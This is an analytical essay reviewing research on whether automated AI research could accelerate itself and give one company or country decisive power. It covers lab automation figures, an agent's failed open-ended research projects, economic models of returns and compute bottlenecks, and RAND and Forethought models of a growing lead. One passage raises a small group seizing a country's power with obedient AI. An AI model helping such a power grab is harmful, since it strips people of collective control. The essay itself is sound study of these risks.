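AI could also get better at most paid work without getting better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI's earnings pay for more computing power and its use generates more data, and both make AI more capable without any new algorithm. For instance, training on an insurer's records of millions of past claims might make a system excellent at handling claims but no better at inventing training methods. AI could become transformative this way while human researchers remained essential.

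Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Coding and mathematics are useful both for AI research and elsewhere, and skill at tasks that are easy to check may eventually carry over to other tasks. Within AI research, they expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, than with designing new model architectures, which is harder to check.

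Their definition of "R&D automatability" gives a reasonable test for premise 1. AI meets this test when it can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. AI that writes nearly all of a company's code does not meet the test if people still have to decide what the code should do.

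### How much research AI does inside the companies

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, AI leads or reaches the level below, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous, which would require it to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

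Anthropic, which calls the index a prototype, measured its own work using Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may eventually allow an independent check.

AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. Suppose a team completes 100 pieces of work a month, and AI then completes 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 out of 135, or 26%, while people do the same work as before. This probably doesn't fully explain such a large rise in six months, but the index alone can't show how much of the rise comes from AI replacing human work.

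In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's agents now do the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff work. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which are shorter than the longest tasks in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish.

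OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens, by type of research activity. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small part of the total. That share may understate the agents' role in planning, because an important decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less supervision.

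OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI is rapidly automating research tasks while people still provide direction. They also find that the remaining human work becomes more important. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

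### A test of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could do without that direction. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their results. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and more money for computing. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

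They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent did the engineering almost unaided. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired its own computing environment, and people had to fix only one software bug. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

The agent's judgement was much worse. It began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the original authors started with, but abandoned them after small and unconvincing experiments. In the work on personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. It used less than half of its budget for model use in each project. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious flaws in the drafts, including many that the human experts later raised. The agent responded by adding caveats instead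 of rethinking the research.

This last result bears on whether research is easy to check. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research, and might even be able to train them on open-ended work by trial and error. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

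Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, co-wrote the study, but the reviews and much of the other material are public so that others can judge. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failure doesn't seem peculiar to one model. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

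Some AI-written papers have passed blind review at conferences or workshops. Kirgis and colleagues give this little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and conference reviewing is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, the results implied that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

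The main uncertainty is how closely these projects resemble the work that improves frontier models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that work is open-ended and how much consists of raising a known score. If most of it is raising a known score, AI could automate much of frontier research even if it still couldn't write a good conference paper.

### Paid work outside the AI companies

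Progress on other kinds of remote work is also fast, but very uneven. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and data analyses, mostly from freelancers. The projects took people an average of about 29 hours. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. Some of the increase may come from better testing conditions, because the newer systems had more suitable software and a second agent to criticise their work.

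GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, gives much higher scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that by February 2026 experts judged GPT-5.2 Pro's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of GDPval's tasks. Most of these tasks involve research and writing, which suit language models, while the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly require images, video or sound. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much paid work AI can do. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and allow no discussion with the client, and the Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that depend on dealing with people. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean workers delegating more tasks to AI, and wouldn't show that AI could take over whole occupations.

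OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A fixed set of past projects may therefore become a poorer guide to the work people are paid to do.

Claude Opus 4.8, which did the engineering for two AI research projects, succeeded on only 8.3% of the freelance projects. It was good at code and experiments, but poor at choosing a research direction and at producing a floor plan a client would pay for. The tests used different software and standards, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will simply master ordinary jobs and then move on to research.

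Neither measure covers physical work, such as lifting a patient or laying bricks. If robots improve more slowly than software, AI may be able to do frontier AI research before it can do most of the world's paid work, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that it will automate many office jobs before that research. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for AI that does most paid work of every kind than for AI that does most office work.

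## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

Economists who have modelled automated AI research find that an intelligence explosion might not follow even if AI can do everything frontier researchers do, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Replacing a thousand researchers with a million automated ones would speed up progress, but premise 2 requires progress to keep accelerating with the same staff and the same computers. Whether that happens depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

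### Why a larger workforce is not enough

Most of this work starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the model relates research effort, *R*, to algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, *A* doubles. The model's central equation is

improvement in A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

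Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers may less than double what they find. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, unless research effort keeps growing. For example, suppose λ and β both equal 1, and automation raises research effort a hundredfold, where it stays. Efficiency at first grows 100 times as fast as before. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient, the growth rate has fallen back to where it started, and it keeps falling.

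The result can change if better algorithms also add to research effort, such as by letting the same computers run more automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the intervals shrink so quickly that efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months. The doublings get faster only if each one takes less than twice as many papers as the one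 before.

Economists summarise this with the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines returns as the number *r* for which doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^r. In the example, returns are about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. In Jones's equation, they equal λ ÷ β. If AI does all the research and the automated workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, progress accelerates when returns are above 1.

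### The condition for acceleration and its first calibration

AI does not yet do all the research, so a gain in efficiency may add much less than a proportional amount to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give a more general condition, a product of three elasticities:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

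They estimate the returns to research effort by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This assumes steady progress, which requires effort to grow just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so returns are about 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute grows by a given factor, so the paper treats the exponential of the index as the level of capability. It also assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as more training compute does. The resulting response is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

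With these two values, the remaining term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Tripling efficiency would then add seven points, which would roughly triple research effort. The next tripling would require that increase in effort to take no longer than the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

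Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold, and tripling efficiency would not quite double research effort. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain over those 16 points.

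### How far the calibration can be trusted

The fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and other technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the true gain was twofold, the loop's strength would be only about 0.3. Total research effort also rises proportionally less than engineers' productivity, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

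Using a different published estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse this conclusion. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold improvement a year for the whole development process. With everything else unchanged, that figure would raise returns from 1 to about 2.1 and the loop's strength to about 1.2.

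The loop may still be below the threshold, because research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, returns are lower than efficiency growth alone suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

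The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest one-point gain on the index may be worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response, by multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI by a measure of how well greater capability substitutes for more copies. Older data put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. The response would reach 0.15 with about half of research spending going to running AI at the higher value, or nearly all of it at the lower value. On this method, the loop gets stronger as companies shift their budgets from salaries and experiments to automated researchers, even if the underlying technology behaves as before.

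Two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss many reasons an acceleration might fade but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. The paper is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but not evidence that it won't do so in 2027.

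### What past returns suggest about full automation

Forethought considers what would happen once AI can do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. The outcome would then depend on returns. Forethought found that software has often improved faster than the number of people working on it has grown. After allowing for improvements that the data miss, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, it guesses that returns are between 1 and 4. It then lowers this range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year while making the historical gains. Progress could either fizzle out or accelerate explosively, depending on where in the lower range returns fall.

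Jones's model also has the problem of counting AI labour only by quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

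In Tadepalli's model, an explosion happens only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which means the returns to each must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks but has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time. Given how human working time is spread across tasks of different lengths, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that AI still can't do. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, compared with only 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.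 When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the choice of ranges.

The capability estimate is probably the less secure of the two, despite its comfortable margin. It relies on the assumptions that a task's length determines whether AI can do it and that the 96 tasks in METR's tests are representative of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' agent failed mainly through poor judgement, which has little to do with how long a task takes.

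Tadepalli also compares the efficiency estimate with earlier estimates of returns to software research:

| Software studied | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
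| Language models, an earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All the ranges except the last include 1. Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, which is some reason to think full automation could produce an acceleration, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. According to Tadepalli, better data on how fast efficiency is improving would do more to settle the question than better data on everything else in the model combined. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

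David Thorstad objects that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume sustained returns. His objection is strong against Good's argument. It is weaker against work that measures returns, but it still applies, because measuring past returns can't show that they will last. Researchers at Forethought accept that returns must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but they doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. The first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that their training could become much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that better algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that finding them will stay easy enough for progress to keep accelerating.

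### Computing power for experiments

A million automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for computing power, because ideas about AI usually need testing and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

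In the basic model, a 1% rise in relative wages goes with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per employee. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and a larger automated workforce could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. The other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments have become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper, because the models have grown so much. The corresponding figure in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

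The difference between the two results matters because, if labour can't replace experiments, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many automated researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which model is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest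 on experiments. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between them shows how uncertain this input is.

Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

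Whitfill and Wu's second model addresses the point about cheaper experiments. If better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion, a company can run no more experiments near the frontier than before. Learning from small experiments is a more promising way around this limit, provided the lessons carry over to large models, but some evidence suggests that they often don't. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Many past discoveries may therefore have depended on growing computing power. But researchers may have focused on methods for large models because they expected more chips each year, and they could look for other methods if the supply stopped growing.

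The supply of computing power would probably keep growing, because AI's earnings would pay for more chips. This growth doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration, which is defined with computing power held fixed, but it would still make AI more capable. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this wider loop, in which AI helps produce goods, better chips and better algorithms. They find that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector could be enough for explosive economic growth.

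This figure depends on the assumption that tasks only people can do never hold back total output. The paper states this assumption and describes such bottlenecks as important. With bottlenecks, growth stays explosive only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Even without them, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth.

### The time each generation takes

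Training a frontier model can take months, and an AI can't use its successor's abilities before the successor exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time it takes to get from one AI to its successor the "generation time". It shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

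Growth could still be faster than exponential even if each generation took the same time to develop. Suppose that a new generation takes three months, and that successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI would be 1,024 times as efficient. The mathematical singularity in many models therefore matters less than it may seem, because hardly anyone expects infinite capability and a thousandfold gain in a year could be decisive without it.

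Companies could also shorten the time between model generations by using more efficient algorithms to train faster. In an example from Forethought, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, and a company uses this to make a training run three times shorter and the model ten times larger. Repeating this would keep shortening training runs, but each time less of the efficiency gain would be left for improving the model, so long training runs would at least slow an intelligence explosion.

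### Growth spurts that fade

AI may also speed up research for a while and then run out of improvements within its reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares researchers to people picking apples and AI agents to robots that pick faster but can't reach the top of the tree. If robots can reach only 60% of the apples, no number of robots can pick the other 40%. Similarly, two agents are not as good as two people, because the first agent will already have made the easy improvements, leaving less for the second to do.

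On this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, after which further progress depends on people. Evidence from early 2026 fits this quite well. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model, and about 20 helped, together making training about 11% faster. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. Two improvements made with AI's help saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, a training method devised by people, saved 21%.

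METR later compared how much agents and people improved that model for the same money. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each further 1%. The curve for agents comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

AI might sustain its own progress even if one generation plateaus, because the next generation can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty say progress can continue without people if doubling AI's time horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double the horizon again in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many useful ideas lie just beyond AI's current reach, which nobody knows. If there are many of moderate difficulty, each generation could find the improvements needed for the next. If the remaining gains come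 mostly from a few deep insights, like the one behind the Muon optimizer, progress may stall until people or a much better model finds them.

Spurts can also end because AI improves only part of a system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. Even if one comes to need almost no compute, the total only halves. Some parts also have natural limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Since AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, its largest gains may come early and in parts of the process where further improvement soon makes little difference.

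### What has happened so far

AI companies have observed faster research, but it is harder to tell whether AI is the cause and whether the speedup will sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. One would expect this contrast if experiments and decisions about what to build now take up most of the research time.

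METR's estimate for Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier, is fairly close to this finding. It implies that AI alone would have made the company's progress about 1.8 times as fast, though the estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Even a clear doubling in the rate of progress would not show that the loop had passed the threshold, because a weaker loop also speeds up progress. Growth in staff and computing power improves AI, which then adds to research effort. If the loop has a constant strength *s* below 1, it eventually multiplies the growth that these outside inputs would cause on their own by 1 ÷ (1 − s). A strength of 0.5 would double the rate of progress, and the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would multiply it by 2.5. In both cases progress would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.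 The best test would be to hold staff and computing power fixed and see whether progress still accelerated, but no leading company has an incentive to try this.

The argument about decisive power depends more on the size of the gain than on whether acceleration lasts. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore also models how much full automation would speed up progress at the start and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. The gain can be large even if progress slows from the beginning. Forethought describes a case with returns of 0.7, in which the first doubling of AI software after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer. Five doublings then take about 300 days and make the software roughly 30 times better. By Forethought's rough comparison, the most advanced AI systems now improve about this much in a year, with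 the help of new chips and rising budgets. The gain after full automation would start from AI that could already do all the research.

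## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

A thirtyfold improvement in AI software within a year would not give its developer decisive power if several rivals made the same improvement at about the same time. Premise 3 requires the leader to pull further ahead. Whether it does depends partly on how many months behind the followers are and partly on how much the leader gains in those months. A follower could stay four months behind for years while the gap between their capabilities becomes enormous.

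### How the same growth rule can preserve or magnify a lead

Davidson's article for Forethought about one country outgrowing the rest of the world compares two kinds of growth. Suppose the leader's economy is twice the size of the follower's. If both grow by 3% a year, the leader will still be twice as large after a century. But if AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then speed up as the economy gets bigger, although he notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

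Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The table shows what happens if the follower starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2%, and the leader with an output of 2 and a growth rate of 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 |
| 24.75 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |
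| 25 | Infinite | 2 | – |

By the time the leader's output becomes infinite, the follower's has only doubled. A smaller lead takes longer to have this effect. If the leader starts only 10% ahead, the follower's output grows elevenfold before the leader's becomes infinite. No real economy's output becomes infinite, but Davidson's argument only requires growth to become fast enough to double output every couple of years. He thinks that with the best possible technology, output could eventually double in weeks.

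The follower in the table stays 25 years behind the leader. It reaches the leader's starting size after 25 years and would then follow the same path. But 25 years of growth make a much larger difference at the end than at the beginning.

### What a country would have to do

Countries also trade, so the right comparison may be between groups of countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the new technology at once, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He finds it plausible that leading in AI would take the United States past half, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than that.

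Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon recover. It might not have to break off trade, since it could get better terms by threatening to. This argument assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. A leader that depended on foreign chip-making machines might lose more than its rivals.

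Davidson is least sure about copying. A follower can adopt what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. AI companies make copying easier by selling access to their models, because customers can train other models on the answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first "thinking" model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Other countries can also buy robots and take them apart.

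Trade would spread the physical technology too. American AI might be abundant, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn a great deal by, for example, teaching German workers to build better robots with German machines. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales that its own companies were competing to make.

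Members of a bloc might also hesitate because some of them could later outgrow the rest. Davidson gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that nobody starts. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from splitting off, or a bloc held together by a common ideology.

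Davidson thinks the leading country would need a concerted effort to outgrow the rest of the world, mainly because other countries could copy it. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI to run its government and economy. He deliberately leaves out the chance that other countries would respond with force.

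### RAND's model of a growing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. These gaps can reinforce one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But copying and catch-up investment tend to close each gap.

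In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once the leader's initial head start is over, two equations describe what happens:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

Deployment means how widely a bloc uses AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio between leader and follower, so a gap of zero means they are equal. Sytsma assumes that *d* is negative, which means that a lead in deployment would fade if nothing else sustained it. The gaps then grow whenever

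b × c > a × d

For example, suppose that *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and two equal gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps grow by about 10% a year, even though each gap would shrink on its own. The condition always holds when *a* is positive, which means that being ahead in technology directly helps the leader get further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion that the follower does not share.

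Scarce hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, but the follower may still not catch up. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, use that hardware to deploy more AI and improve it, and so earn still more. Sytsma finds that this loop can widen the gap even as the technology spreads.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months and following each run for 20 years. The gap closed in about 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. In 39 to 62% of runs, the leader's income became at least a hundred times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the remaining runs, the gap was formally growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

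### What the simulation results depend on

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive *a*, which means that a technological lead reinforces itself. But Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero, so most runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start.

This assumption largely determines the result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a lead in technology reinforces itself, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, compared with 51% across Sytsma's runs.

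Other ranges also favour a growing lead. Sytsma drew *b* and *c* from the range 0 to 1, because no data exist on either, so their product averages 0.25. When *a* is negative, *a* × *d* cannot exceed 0.108. With plentiful hardware, the loop between technology and deployment therefore usually outweighs the forces that close the gaps.

The upper limit of 0.50 is doubtful. Sytsma derived it from Forethought's work on automated AI research by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage. The result, about 0.5, appears to measure how much faster the leader's technology improves each year, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds. If the leader's technology starts out 65% better, after five years it would be about 20 times as good under the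 first interpretation and about 440 times as good under the second.

None of these shares is a probability, and Sytsma says the report doesn't forecast AGI or claim that such a gap is inevitable. The model is more useful for showing which forces would have to outweigh which others for a lead to grow. It also suggests that the cause of a growing lead affects whether a follower can stop it. In one test, the follower restricted the leader's access to computing and supplies once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in about 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of those with it. The follower would also have less time to act if technology were self-reinforcing. Sytsma's short article of the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives median times to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing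 technology and 14.5 years without it.

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, a stronger claim than that AI can do most paid work. If some necessary jobs still need people, using more AI adds less to output, at least until AI does nearly everything. Sytsma shows that a lead can still grow in this case, but it would probably grow at a different rate. The model has no explicit trade in goods or services, which is where Davidson expects much of the copying to happen, and no third countries that could side with the follower. It also assumes that AI always does what its operators intend.

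### How quickly rivals copy AI now

Much of the evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each day from January to late May 2026. It counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier model and a result too close to call didn't count. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

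More recent estimates of the lag are longer but cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Its comparison used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

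Test scores can give a different impression. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models scored only 3% below their American rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The estimate uses LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A two-point difference on one benchmark is hard to convert into months of lead, and the last few points may be much harder to gain than the rest.

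These estimates of the lag are more likely to be too short than too long. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus on public scores. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also points out that the leading companies don't always release their best models. If a company uses a new model for its own research for four months before selling it, a rival that appears four months behind may really be eight months behind.

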